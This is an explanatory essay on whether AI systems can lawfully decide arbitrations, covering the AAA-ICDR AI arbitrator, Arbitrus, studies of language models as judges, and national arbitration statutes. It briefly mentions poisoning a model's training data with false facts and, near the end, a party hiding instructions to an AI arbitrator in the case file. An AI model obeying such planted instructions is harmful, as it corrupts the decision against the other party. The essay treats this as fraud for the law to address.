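# Can Consent Delegate Binding Decisions to AI Systems? Arbitration Law and Human Review

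## How does arbitration turn consent into a binding decision?

Arbitration is a private way of settling disputes. Two parties agree to have a person they choose, the arbitrator, decide their dispute instead of going to court. The arbitrator's decision, called an award, binds both sides much as a court judgment would. If the loser does not pay, the winner can ask a court to force payment. Businesses often arbitrate cross-border disputes because neither side wants to litigate in the other's home courts. Arbitration differs from mediation, where a third person helps the parties settle but cannot impose a result.

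Until recently, arbitrators were always human, deciding cases alone or as a panel (a tribunal). AI systems can now read a case file and write a reasoned decision. Whether parties can agree to let an AI system decide their dispute, and whether courts would have to enforce the result, depends on what an agreement to arbitrate does. This is easiest to see in a small case.

### An unpaid invoice

Suppose a New Jersey builder puts up a warehouse for a company from Singapore. The company withholds the final $90,000 payment, saying the floor has cracked. Under the arbitration clause in their contract, a single arbitrator, who must be an engineer, will decide any dispute arising from the contract, and the seat will be New York. The seat is mainly a legal address. It determines which arbitration law governs the proceedings and which courts can annul the award.

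The clause gives an arbitrator power over the dispute and takes away each party's right to have a court decide it, according to the International Council for Commercial Arbitration (ICCA) handbook for judges (2024). If the builder sues anyway, the company can ask the court to send the case to arbitration, and the court must do so if the clause is valid and covers the dispute. The New York Convention, a 1958 treaty with 172 member states, imposes this duty and also requires those states to enforce foreign awards.

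The Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) of 1925 governs arbitration in the United States. Its only formal requirement is a valid written agreement, according to *International arbitration law and rules in the USA*, a guide by the law firm CMS. Courts treat the arbitration clause as separate from the rest of the contract. If the company argues that the builder tricked it into signing the contract, the arbitrator decides that claim. A court will hear it only if the alleged trick concerned the arbitration clause itself.

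Next the parties appoint the engineer by whatever method they agreed. If they agreed on none, or the company stalls, either side can ask a court to make the appointment. The builder then submits the contract, the invoice and the site diary, and the company submits photographs and an expert report on the floor. The arbitrator has wide discretion over procedure and may decide without an oral hearing. She must be impartial and give both sides notice and a chance to present their evidence. If the company ignores her letters, she can usually go ahead without it.

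She finds that part of the floor is defective, deducts $15,000 and awards the builder $75,000. Most losing parties pay at this point. If the company does not, the builder can ask a US court to confirm the award, which turns the award into a court judgment. If the company's money is in Singapore, the builder can take the award and the arbitration agreement to a court there and ask it to enforce the award under the Convention.

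### Where the arbitrator's power comes from

Unlike a judge, an arbitrator has no power over a defendant who never agreed to arbitrate. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lamps Plus, Inc., et al. v. Frank Varela* (2019), Chief Justice Roberts began from the rule that courts must enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. He wrote that arbitrators "wield only the authority they are given", as quoted in the National Law Review. The parties choose whom they arbitrate with, which issues they submit, what rules apply and who decides.

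Courts therefore look closely at whether there was an agreement at all. In *Dallah v. Pakistan* (2010), the UK Supreme Court held that an arbitrator may form a preliminary view of her own jurisdiction, but that an enforcing court must investigate the question afresh. The judges reasoned that a contract cannot give a tribunal power over someone who never entered into it. Courts can still disagree about whether someone entered into an agreement. ICCA describes an award made in Paris against a Kuwaiti company, Kout Food Group. The UK Supreme Court applied English law, found no real prospect of showing that Kout had joined the arbitration agreement, and refused enforcement. About a year later, France's highest civil court applied French law and upheld the same award.

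Consent also covers who decides. In a 1978 case before the Florence Court of Appeal, the parties had agreed on three arbitrators. The two they appointed agreed on the outcome and never named a third, which English law, the law of the seat, then allowed. The Italian court refused enforcement even though the two would have outvoted a third arbitrator. Other courts have been less strict. A Hong Kong judge enforced an award despite a departure from the agreed composition that he considered trivial, and ICCA suggests that enforcement may be justified even when a lawyer sat in place of the "commercial man" the clause required. How much a departure matters is therefore a question of degree, and replacing a person with a machine would be a far larger departure than any of these.

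Still, consent alone does not make an agreement to arbitrate binding. Before 1925, American courts refused, with rare exceptions, to hold parties to their promises to arbitrate future disputes. Those parties had consented, but they lacked a statute that gave their consent legal effect. Such a statute can also limit what the agreement achieves.

### Why courts leave mistakes alone

*Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008, reproduced on FindLaw) shows such a limit. A landlord and its tenant, Mattel, were in court over who would pay to clean up a polluted industrial site. They agreed to arbitrate under terms requiring the judge to overturn the award if the arbitrator got the law wrong. The arbitrator ruled for Mattel. The judge found a legal error and sent the case back, and the arbitrator then ruled for the landlord.

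The US Supreme Court held, six to three, that the parties could not add this kind of review to the FAA's fast-track procedure. Under the Act a court "must grant" confirmation unless one of the listed exceptions applies. The main ones appear in Justia's *9 U.S.C. § 10* (2024):

- corruption, fraud or undue means in obtaining the award;
- evident partiality or corruption in the arbitrator;
- misconduct, such as refusing to hear material evidence;
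- arbitrators exceeding their powers, or executing them so badly that there is no final and definite award.

All of these concern extreme conduct, Justice Souter reasoned, and an honest mistake of law is different in kind. He also argued that if parties could bargain for full appeals, arbitration would become a prelude to litigation and lose its main virtue, speed. Justice Stevens objected that Congress had passed the Act to enforce agreements, and that the Court was now refusing to enforce a reasonable one. His objection has force, but the majority's reading is the law for the FAA's expedited procedure. The Court left open whether parties might get wider review by another route, such as state law.

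A second reason for restraint rests more directly on consent. The builder and the company bargained for the engineer's reading of their contract, so a judge who substituted her own would be giving them something they had agreed to do without. In *Oxford Health v. Sutter* (2013), the Supreme Court said that the risk of mistakes, even grave ones, "is the price of agreeing to arbitration", as quoted by JD Supra. An arbitrator need only be "arguably construing" the contract. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* raised the concern that an arbitrator might meet this standard merely by stating that he is relying on the contract, however implausible his reasoning.

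So if the engineer misreads the clause on defects, the company will normally have to pay anyway. A court can correct an evident miscalculation, such as if she subtracted $15,000 from $90,000 and wrote $57,000. Federal courts in New York also recognise a narrow exception for "manifest disregard of the law", where an arbitrator knew a clear rule and refused to apply it, but CMS reports that they very rarely annul awards on that basis. Courts enforcing foreign awards under the Convention likewise do not treat an error of fact or law as a reason to refuse. Anyone who agrees to arbitrate accepts the decision-maker's errors in advance, so the choice of decision-maker matters much more than it would if there were an appeal.

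### Annulment at the seat and refusal abroad

The company has two ways to resist the award. It can ask a court in New York to annul the award ("vacate" it, in American usage), and it has three months to serve notice of that challenge. Or it can wait until the builder seeks enforcement in Singapore and ask the court there to refuse.

Only the courts of the seat can annul an award, and annulment normally takes effect abroad too, because it is a ground on which other states may refuse enforcement. *Court Decisions*, a digest of rulings under the Convention, explains that a refusal to enforce the award in Singapore would in principle not bind courts elsewhere. The builder could therefore try again in any other country where the company has assets.

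French courts sometimes enforce awards that a court at the seat has annulled, under French law, which is more favorable to enforcement than the Convention. A losing party's conduct at the seat may also limit its options later. In 2023 Singapore's Court of Appeal would not let India reopen an objection to jurisdiction that the court at the seat had already rejected. A Berlin court went further and barred a company from raising objections that it could have raised at the seat, in Ukraine, but had not.

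An enforcing court can refuse only on the seven grounds in Article V of the Convention:

1. **Invalid agreement:** the arbitration agreement was invalid, or a party lacked the capacity to make it.
2. **Inability to present one's case:** a party did not receive proper notice or had no fair chance to be heard.
3. **Decision beyond the mandate:** the arbitrator decided something the parties had not submitted.
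4. **Irregular tribunal or procedure:** the tribunal or procedure departed from the parties' agreement or, if they had none, from the law of the place of arbitration.
5. **Award annulled or not binding:** the award does not yet bind the parties, or a court at the seat has annulled or suspended it.
6. **Non-arbitrable subject:** the enforcing state reserves this kind of dispute for its courts, as many do with divorce or bankruptcy.
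7. **Public policy:** enforcement would offend the basic principles of the enforcing state's legal order.

The party resisting enforcement must prove one of the first five grounds. A court can raise the last two on its own initiative because they protect the state's interests. Parties can waive only some of the seven grounds.

Courts read all the grounds for refusal narrowly. In the decisions that ICCA's yearbook has reported over forty-five years, courts refused enforcement in only about one case in ten. That figure covers only reported court cases, so it leaves out awards that losers paid without a court fight. In one of the refusals, *Iran Aircraft v. Avco*, a company had followed the advice of the tribunal's chairman and submitted summaries of its invoices instead of the invoices themselves. The chairman was later replaced, and the tribunal rejected the claim for lack of evidence. An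 American appeals court refused to enforce the award because the company had been unable to present its case. The court did not need to decide whether the tribunal was right about the damages.

The Convention leaves annulment to national law, and national arbitration laws tend to follow either the FAA or the Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration. The Model Law is a template statute that countries can enact as it stands or adapt. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted it in 1985 and amended it in 2006. Its rules on enforcement are almost identical to the Convention's. The status table from UNCITRAL (2026) includes Germany, India, Japan and Mexico among the countries that have enacted or adapted the Model Law, but not France. About a dozen US states have also based arbitration laws on it, though New York has not.

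### Three ways to bring in AI

AI could enter the warehouse dispute in three ways, and each puts a different strain on the parties' consent.

In an **AI-assisted award**, a human decides and uses AI for research, summaries or wording. The engineer might have a system condense 600 pages of site diary before she reads the important entries herself. The parties chose her and she still makes the decision, but it is unclear how far their consent to her extends to her tools. If the summary omits the one entry about the floor and she never opens the diary, the software has shaped the outcome in a way the parties did not agree to and may never discover.

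In an **AI-drafted award**, an AI system proposes the outcome and the reasons, and a human reviews and signs them. The AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) offer for construction disputes works this way. If the arbitration clause calls for an engineer, an engineer's signature satisfies it on paper. But the parties agreed to her judgment, and her signature does not prove that she exercised any. Even when both parties knowingly chose AI drafting, one may expect a human decision that starts from a machine's draft, while the other expects a machine's decision with a human check. Which of these they get depends on how she reviews the draft, which they cannot see from the award.

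In an **AI-made award**, no human decides the merits. Consent could be clearest here, since the clause might name the system and say that nobody will review its decision. But the law may not give even a clear agreement the effect the parties want, as *Hall Street* shows. The Convention does not define "arbitral award", and *Court Decisions* concludes that whether an AI-made decision qualifies appears to depend on the law governing the award. Some legal systems already recognise private decisions that bind only as contracts, such as Italy's *arbitrato irrituale* (informal arbitration), where a winner whose opponent will not pay has to sue on the contract. An AI-made decision might be treated the same way. The company would then owe the builder $75,000, but the builder would have no award to enforce in Singapore.

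## What AI arbitrators exist, and how well do they decide?

The AAA-ICDR, which has administered more than eight million disputes since 1926, now offers AI-drafted awards that a human arbitrator reviews and signs. Under the rules of Fortuna Arbitration, a small American company, an AI system called Arbitrus decides the merits and a human agent of the company signs the result. Most of the evidence on how well such systems decide comes from experiments on general-purpose language models, not from either service.

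### The AAA-ICDR's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator opened to users on 3 November 2025. At first it took only construction disputes between two parties who both opted in and wanted a decision based only on documents, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) describes it as the first tool that a major arbitral institution has used to generate awards. The law firm adds that the documents-only limit excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is believable.

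The American Arbitration Association (AAA) built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, according to its announcement *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler, two lawyers writing in Law360 (2025), put the number of awards closer to 1,400 and say that all of those cases were decided on documents alone.

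The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, set out the procedure for AI-led arbitration. The example assumes that the warehouse builder uses this procedure against an American owner, because the AAA planned at launch to add cross-border features later.

1. **Filing:** The builder files online and pays $2,500, which covers both the AAA's fee and the human arbitrator's pay.
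2. **Opting in:** The owner has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the builder. Where the contract already calls for AAA arbitration, the case moves to the ordinary procedure.
3. **Uploading:** The builder, the owner and then the builder again submit arguments, evidence and legal authorities, with ten business days for each turn. If the owner files nothing, the case goes ahead anyway.
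4. **Checking the summaries:** The system summarizes each side's claims and evidence, lists the key issues and builds a timeline. Both parties can comment on the result.
5. **Appointing the human:** The AI system picks one arbitrator from the AAA's roster. She must disclose any conflict of interest, and the AAA replaces her if a party objects on grounds such as bias.
6. **Analyzing the issues:** The system analyzes the case issue by issue, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis.
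7. **Drafting:** The system writes a proposed award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it.
8. **Signing:** She signs the award, which is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. After that she can correct only clerical and arithmetical errors.

The parties check the inputs to the analysis but never see the analysis or the draft award. If the system summarizes both sides correctly but misreads the clause on defects, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award is final. The law firm Klemchuk notes in *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* that the AAA has not published firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the submissions and the draft. The firm also asks how involved arbitrators will be once a high volume of cases becomes routine.

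According to the law firm Dechert, the human arbitrator first weighs the case summary and the parties' comments, then directs the system to produce the legal analysis and the award. An arbitrator who uses that first stage well could steer the outcome before she sees any machine-written conclusion.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) describes the roles of the AI and the human in two ways. In the questions and answers on its *AI Arbitrator* page, it says that a human always decides the outcome and that the system makes no case decisions on its own. Under its rules, however, the parties agree that the AI arbitrator will reach a "preliminary decision", which the human reviews, changes where necessary and finalizes. The AAA discloses on the page that the AI drafts a proposed award, so both descriptions fit an AI-drafted award, but it calls the AI's output a decision only in the rules.

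Software faults can also affect what the human arbitrator sees. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of July 2026, the AAA fixed a defect that had let arbitrators move on to the amounts before giving their required feedback on the key issues. It fixed another that let the award stage use an unfinished analysis. Of the four known faults that remained, one only sent duplicate emails. The others could keep the analysis of key issues or the case summary from appearing, or wrongly indicate that the claimant had filed no position statement. The AAA invited affected users to contact it so that it could confirm the arbitrator had everything. These are ordinary bugs in a new product, but an arbitrator who relied on the screen without opening the file could reject a claim without having read the argument for it.

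### Speed, cost and demand

Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports the AAA's claim that the tool can cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45. On its own page, the AAA advertises a smaller gain in speed, 20–25%, along with cost savings of 35–45%. The two claims about speed are hard to reconcile, because going from 60 days to 30, or from 75 to 45, is a cut of 40–50%. The 45-day figure is also hard to square with the timetable in the rules. If everyone uses the full time allowed, forty business days (eight weeks) pass before the parties begin to comment on the summaries, so a case can finish in 45 days only if the parties file early or the days are counted from after the filing date.

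The savings figures also came first from "early testing", as the American Arbitration Association (2025) described it in October 2025, before the tool launched. On its page, the association now calls similar figures "early results". But the tool had issued no awards as of March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), so there were no completed cases to measure for at least its first four months.

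By December 2026 the AAA had also opened the tool to commercial disputes. Cases must still have two parties and no hearing. In July the platform accepted only claims for money and offered no binding arbitration in California, where the state Senate had voted in January to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Bates and Torres-Fowler had warned that expansion would depend on finding other sets of documents-only cases to train the tool on. A system trained on disputes over floors and change orders may have learned little about, say, software licences.

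The AAA's page for the tool doesn't list the number of cases, or how often and how much arbitrators change the drafts. JAMS, the AAA's main American competitor, had done much less with AI by February 2026. Bloomberg Government reports that it offered AI transcription and rules for disputes about AI systems.

Quinn Emanuel attributes the slow start partly to the need for both parties to agree, either in the contract or after a dispute arises. Agreement is hard to get after a dispute arises because an owner who is withholding $90,000, for example, gains from delay and has little reason to choose a faster procedure. The firm also wonders whether parties will start writing clauses that require a human arbitrator.

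Surveys suggest more openness to AI than the early caseload does. Bates and Torres-Fowler report that respondents to Queen Mary University of London's 2025 arbitration survey were receptive to AI when it is explainable, disclosed and supervised. *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), announced a survey conducted with the legal research company Jus Mundi. It found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who do not. The AAA concludes that trust grows with experience, but it could equally be that people who already trusted AI were more likely to start using it. Lawyers who trust AI to find cases may also not want it to write awards.

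In March 2026 the AAA also launched the Resolution Simulator, which lets parties try the system before they commit to it. The simulator applies the same reasoning to one side's submissions and returns a non-binding simulated decision (American Arbitration Association, 2026).

### Arbitrus: a ruling with no human decider

Kimo Gandall, a Harvard law student, founded Fortuna Arbitration with the computer scientist Kenny McLaren and the lawyer Brian Potts. They planned to launch Arbitrus on 3 February 2025, offering arbitration at a tenth of the usual cost, according to LawNext's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service Promising Reduced Costs* (2025). Law360's *Founders Of 'AI Judge' Arbitrus On Arbitration Tech's Promise* reports their estimate that the cost would drop from an average of $100,000 to a flat $10,000.

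Fortuna Arbitration's (2025) rules include a clause for parties to copy into their contracts. It sends every dispute to arbitration that "will utilize Arbitrus.ai or other AI systems" that the company owns, licenses or operates. The clause does not say that the AI system decides. It refers to "the arbitrator assigned by Fortuna Arbitration", and the rules define an arbitrator as a human employee or agent. Someone who signed after reading only the clause could reasonably expect a person to decide the dispute using software.

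In an Arbitrus case, the respondent has seven days to answer and the claimant has seven days to reply. Arbitrus may order the parties to produce documents and may hold a hearing, but only in writing. It must rule within three days. Fortuna's staff may look at the ruling before it goes out, but they are required to only when Arbitrus dismisses a case or decides it early. A human agent then signs the award "on behalf of Arbitrus.ai". The signature resembles the one on an AAA award, but the award is AI-made, because the rules don't require the signer to have considered who should win.

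The losing party can appeal to a human on limited grounds. It can argue that Arbitrus broke the procedural rules, invented a case or a fact, applied a rule unrelated to the dispute, or relied on an unrelated source. It cannot argue that Arbitrus weighed the evidence badly. The rules give the example of a video in which someone whose face is obscured breaks a vase. If Arbitrus finds the video sufficient, the loser cannot appeal that finding. If an appeal succeeds, the human can order a retrial but cannot reverse the decision on the merits.

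A party may also have the right to appeal an Arbitrus award without having the right to know the reasons for it. Arbitrus need not explain an award unless the parties ask for reasons in writing beforehand or the arbitrator considers them appropriate, but several grounds of appeal depend on what the ruling cites. A party who received no reasons would struggle to show, for example, that Arbitrus had invented a precedent.

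For the $90,000 warehouse claim, Arbitrus would cost more than the AAA's tool, even though it has no human arbitrator. Under Fortuna's rules, filing the claim would cost $5,000 and closing it would cost another $5,000, which the loser pays. The AAA charges the builder $2,500, including a human arbitrator. Fortuna compares Arbitrus with conventional arbitration, where lawyers and hearings can account for much of the expense.

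### Do language models follow the law?

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case differed in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision fitted the precedents. Sympathy was legally irrelevant, so a decision-maker applying the law should have responded only to precedent.

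The judges discounted precedent and ruled more often for the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students in the original research had tended to do. Legal scholars call this style formalism. *Judge AI* contrasts it with the realism of judges, who sometimes set a rule aside when it leads to a result they think is wrong.

A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), reports that other leading models behaved the same way. It also repeated Klerman and Spamann's later study of judges with GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model. GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome in 100% of cases and the judges in 52%. Neither the judges nor the model favored the more sympathetic party.

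A language model from 2025 applied settled rules to settled facts better than experienced judges did. This matters a good deal in arbitration, because courts will not correct an honest mistake of law. But most construction disputes differ from these experiments. In the war crimes study, everyone worked from the same stated facts and had to decide what followed from them. In the warehouse dispute, the hard part is finding the facts. The arbitrator must decide whether the floor cracked because the builder poured it badly or because the owner overloaded it, when the site diary and the expert report point to different causes. A perfect score on applying precedent is little evidence of how well a model would do this.

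People also disagree about whether formalism is desirable. Posner and Saran (2025) concluded in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that AI should support judges and not try to replicate them, because human judgment has a value of its own. That argument is weaker when two companies want their contract applied as written than when the parties chose an engineer for her sense of what is reasonable on a building site. In April 2026, Posner still thought models were unlikely to replace judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

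### Would the same case come out the same way twice?

An AI system can be perfectly consistent and still disagree with other systems. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five leading models on a classic problem in contract law. A supplier has promised goods to one buyer, but a second buyer offers so much more that the supplier could break the first contract, compensate the first buyer in full and still come out ahead. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time.

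The models were giving business advice, not deciding a case, and an arbitrator would award compensation for the breach whichever view it took. But some contracts leave room for judgment, such as whether a party acted in good faith, and how a model generally treats broken promises could affect those decisions. Parties who agree to "an AI arbitrator" therefore know little about what they have agreed to until they know which model it is. Fortuna's clause lets the company use any AI system it owns, licenses or operates, so the parties may not know which model will decide their case even after they sign.

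Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* reports on a panel where researchers discussed evidence that irrelevant changes in a question's wording altered models' answers about the meaning of legal texts, and that the answers can shift over months. One panelist concluded that "inherently random and arbitrary choices" in the models' design keep them from standing in for an ordinary reader. She also described work by Google researchers showing that an outsider can plant false facts in a model's training data for as little as $60. The panelists agreed that judges should not surrender their decisions to a model.

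*Silicon Formalism* shows that such instability is not inevitable, at least where the law gives a clear answer. The risk is greater in close cases. Suppose someone ran the warehouse file through a system a hundred times, and the builder won 55 times and the owner 45. The parties would receive only one of those awards, and its reasons might sound as confident as those in an easy case. Human arbitrators may be just as variable, but nobody can test this by running the same hearing twice with the same arbitrator. Anyone with access to an AI system can run that test, and the provider could publish the results.

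Fortuna comes close to conceding this point in its rules. It sells predictions of how it would rule and describes them as probabilities, so an 80% chance of winning is no guarantee. Some of that uncertainty comes from not yet knowing what the other side will argue. Parties could also use the predictions to exploit any sensitivity to wording. The rules forbid predictions once someone has filed the case, but before then a claimant could buy them for several versions of its argument and file the one that scored best. The AAA's simulator may allow something similar, since it uses the same reasoning as the real tool. A party cannot privately test drafts on a human arbitrator in this way.

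### What does agreement with past awards prove?

The AAA said before the launch that it would benchmark draft awards to keep them aligned with expert human judgment. Agreement with human decisions is a natural test for a system trained on past awards, but it doesn't measure whether those decisions are correct.

A system's rate of agreement with past awards can differ from its accuracy. If arbitrators decided 85 of 100 old cases correctly, a system that reproduced every award would score 100% for agreement but be wrong in 15 cases, while a system that decided all 100 correctly would score only 85%. *Silicon Formalism* reports that GPT-5 was legally correct every time and the judges 52% of the time, so the model would have scored 52% if graded by its agreement with the judges.

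Past awards are an especially weak standard for testing AI arbitrators because almost nobody corrects them. An appeal court can overturn a judge's legal error and alert later readers to it, but an arbitrator's error usually stands, so a system trained on awards may learn the mistakes too. If the arbitrators on a roster share a habit, such as splitting the difference when the evidence is thin, the system may also learn that, and comparing its decisions with more awards from the same roster would not reveal it. The comparison also means little unless the developers keep the test cases out of the training data.

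Agreement with human arbitrators matters because companies that choose AAA arbitration want roughly the decision an experienced AAA arbitrator would give. In a dispute over workmanship, there may be no better standard of correctness. A high agreement score on cases the system had not seen would show that it usually gives such a decision. Testing for agreement would also help catch gross failures, such as overlooking a counterclaim.

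Testing correctness requires cases with a known answer. Researchers can write such cases, as they did for the judges, or independent experts can decide real cases without knowing which award came from a human and which from the system. The AAA has the case files and the roster of arbitrators that such a test would need.

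## Can an AI system be an arbitrator in law?

Some countries let only human beings act as arbitrators, so an award made by an AI system will be invalid there even if both parties agreed to use one. In other countries, the arbitration statute leaves open whether an arbitrator must be human. Lawyers then have to work out what the statute's drafters, who had never seen a machine decide a dispute, meant by words like "arbitrator" and "award".

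### Countries that require a human

Article 1023 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure says that arbitrators "must have legal capacity and be natural persons" (quoted in translation in Part I of *The Silicon Arbiter*, Evans 2026). A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a legal person such as a company. Legal capacity is the ability to take on binding obligations, which young children lack. An AI system meets neither requirement. The Dutch rule covers every arbitration with its seat in the Netherlands, including cross-border ones. Portugal's arbitration act contains a similar rule.

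Suppose the builder and the Singapore company had chosen Amsterdam as their seat and named an AI system as sole arbitrator. Pietro Ortolani, a professor of digital conflict resolution, explains in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Debate* (2026) that a court applying a statute like the Dutch one could annul a machine's decision or treat it as if it had never existed. Either outcome could give the court in Singapore a ground to refuse enforcement.

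Article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure likewise reserves the role for a *personne physique*, a natural person, with the full exercise of his or her rights. If the parties name a company, it can organize the arbitration but cannot decide it. However, this rule applies only to domestic arbitration. Article 1506 lists the domestic rules that also apply to international cases, and it omits Article 1450. As Evans notes, parties to an international arbitration in France may even appoint a legal entity. The warehouse dispute is international, so a Paris seat would avoid the ban. But that would not establish that an AI system can arbitrate, because an AI system, unlike a company, is not a legal person.

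### Statutes that leave the point open

No article of the Model Law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person. The law defines an arbitral tribunal as a sole arbitrator or a panel of arbitrators, and it leaves "arbitrator" undefined. Several articles, however, are worded as if arbitrators were human. Article 12, for example, requires a person approached about an appointment to disclose anything likely to raise justifiable doubts about his impartiality, and Article 31 requires the arbitrators to sign the award.

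The English Arbitration Act 1996 was also clearly written with human arbitrators in mind. Under section 26 an arbitrator's authority is personal and ends at death, and under section 24 a court can remove an arbitrator who is physically or mentally incapable of conducting the proceedings. But a rule about what happens when an arbitrator dies does not strictly imply that an arbitrator must be mortal. Section 1 favours a more permissive reading, since it sets out the principle that parties should be free to agree how to resolve their disputes, subject only to safeguards that the public interest requires.

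Evans cites Robert Walters's 2025 survey of arbitration laws in eleven jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore, Japan and India. None of these laws "clearly and unequivocally" provided for a robot arbitrator. Evans treats this as part of an international consensus that arbitrators must be human, but the survey shows only that the laws don't expressly permit robot arbitrators. It doesn't distinguish countries that rejected the idea from countries that never considered it.

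### Does the New York Convention require a human?

The New York Convention does not expressly require a human arbitrator. Federico Ast, who founded and runs the online dispute platform Kleros, argues in the Kluwer Arbitration Blog debate that it requires only a binding determination by a competent tribunal under a valid agreement. Ast has a commercial interest in this reading, though he concedes that a human decision-maker may have been assumed in the 1950s. Ortolani reaches the same conclusion from the fact that some national laws allow legal persons to arbitrate. If a company can make an award, it is hard to maintain that a principle common to all legal systems limits the role to human beings.

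Ortolani doesn't think this helps AI systems much. Very few countries allow companies to act as arbitrators, and it is unclear whether their rules could extend to something without legal personality. Without it, an AI system cannot accept an appointment, owe a duty or pay damages. When the engineer accepts her appointment, she takes on duties to both sides, such as disclosing that she once worked for the builder, and the parties can hold her to those duties or ask a court to remove her.

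The company that operates the system can do all of these things, so the parties might name the company as arbitrator instead. But according to Evans, a company arbitrates by designating human representatives, who hear and decide the case. A company that only ran the software would not be arbitrating in that sense.

Sophie Nappert, an independent arbitrator in London, makes a deeper objection in the same Kluwer Arbitration Blog debate. She sees a valid argument that the Convention's concept of an award includes "an ineffable human element", because people want to be ruled thoughtfully and not mechanically. That desire may well explain why many people recoil from AI arbitrators, but a court would find the argument hard to apply. Courts enforce awards by careless and unimaginative arbitrators without asking how thoughtful they were.

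Lehmann, in *The New York Convention's Borderline*, bases a similar intuition on the effects of an award. He argues that when states let arbitration displace their courts, they gave up judicial power for a search for a fair and just decision, not for any method the parties might choose. If the builder and the company tossed a coin, the result would not be an award, even if a private person watched the toss and wrote it up as one. He argues that today's language models cannot produce an award either, because they predict what human arbitrators would probably decide and have no opinion of their own about what is fair.

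Lehmann's point about prediction is the weaker part of his case. An arbitrator who follows precedent also asks what earlier decision-makers did, and Lehmann admits that human arbitrators often give formal reasons that hide their real ones. He limits his verdict to current models, meaning systems of the early ChatGPT era, and leaves open whether later ones might qualify. Yet he also concludes that an arbitrator must be a human giving a personal opinion, a requirement that no improvement in AI could satisfy. If the test is instead a search for a fair result, better systems might one day pass it, so his argument depends on which test he means.

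### Evans's case against AI-made awards

David Evans, a Boston lawyer, has made the fullest argument that American courts cannot enforce an award made by an AI system. He assumes that the parties validly agreed to use the system, but argues that a court still could not confirm its decision under section 9 of the Federal Arbitration Act unless Congress amends the Act. He cites no case in which a court has ruled on such an award, so both he and his opponents are predicting what judges would do.

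Evans starts from *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court described a statute's meaning as fixed at the time of enactment. He concludes that courts cannot update the FAA, a 1925 statute, to suit new technology. But the Court was quoting part of a sentence from an earlier tax case, *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), and the full sentence adds that "new applications may arise in light of changes in the world". Justice Gorsuch gave the example of electronic pay transfers, which count as "money" under a 1937 law even though they may have been uncommon then. *Missouri Pacific Railroad v. United States* made the same distinction in 1926, a year after Congress passed the FAA, holding that a statute's application could embrace "new conditions and new instrumentalities" while its meaning stayed the same. Evans therefore has to show that the 1925 meaning of "arbitrator"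 excludes machines, not just that AI is new.

Early twentieth-century dictionaries give considerable support to the view that an arbitrator must be a person. The 1910 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* defined an arbitrator as "a private, disinterested person, chosen by the parties", and Webster's 1913 definition also began with "a person". In *Wisconsin Central*, the Court took "money" to mean a medium of exchange, which an electronic transfer can be, but an AI system does not become a person in the ordinary sense by doing an arbitrator's job. The dictionary writers were not trying to exclude machines, since only a person could have decided a dispute in 1910, but a judge who relies on dictionaries of the period would probably still take the word "person" at face value.

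Evans's evidence from the rest of the Act is mixed. He relies on section 5, which calls an arbitrator "he". But the official text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 9—Arbitration* (2024), also uses "he" and "himself" for the parties, who are often companies. Evans also writes that section 9 requires awards to be in writing and signed by the arbitrators, but it contains no such requirement. The Act's rule on arbitrators' signatures is in section 7 and applies to the summons they send to a witness. Section 7 supports him better in another way, because the witness must "attend before" the arbitrators, and it is odd to imagine someone attending before a computer program. However, arbitrators need not summon anyone, and in a documents-only case they usually won't.

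The operative words of section 9 also leave a gap, because they refer to "the award made pursuant to the arbitration" without mentioning an arbitrator. Letters Blogatory's *The Robot Arbitrator Can't Issue Confirmable Awards*, by a lawyer who at first worked with Evans on the argument, fills the gap from elsewhere in the Act. The heading of section 9 is "Award of arbitrators", section 5 provides for a single arbitrator unless the parties agree otherwise, and section 11 covers cases where the arbitrators "have awarded" on something outside their remit. Together, these make it fairly clear that an award needs an arbitrator.

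### Could a court review an AI-made award?

Evans treats section 10 of the Act, which lists the grounds for annulling an award, as decisive evidence. He argues that each ground presupposes someone capable of moral failure, leaving a "vacatur gap" in which no court could correct an AI system's errors and biases.

The gap is narrower than he claims. Section 10 covers an award "procured by corruption, fraud, or undue means", and the wording isn't limited to misconduct by the arbitrator. If the company forged its expert report, or hid instructions to the AI system in the file, it would have procured the award by fraud even though the system had no dishonest intent. A court can also decide that an arbitrator exceeded her powers by comparing the award with the agreement, without knowing what she was thinking. If the system ordered the company to pay for a second warehouse that nobody had mentioned,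 that comparison would show the excess.

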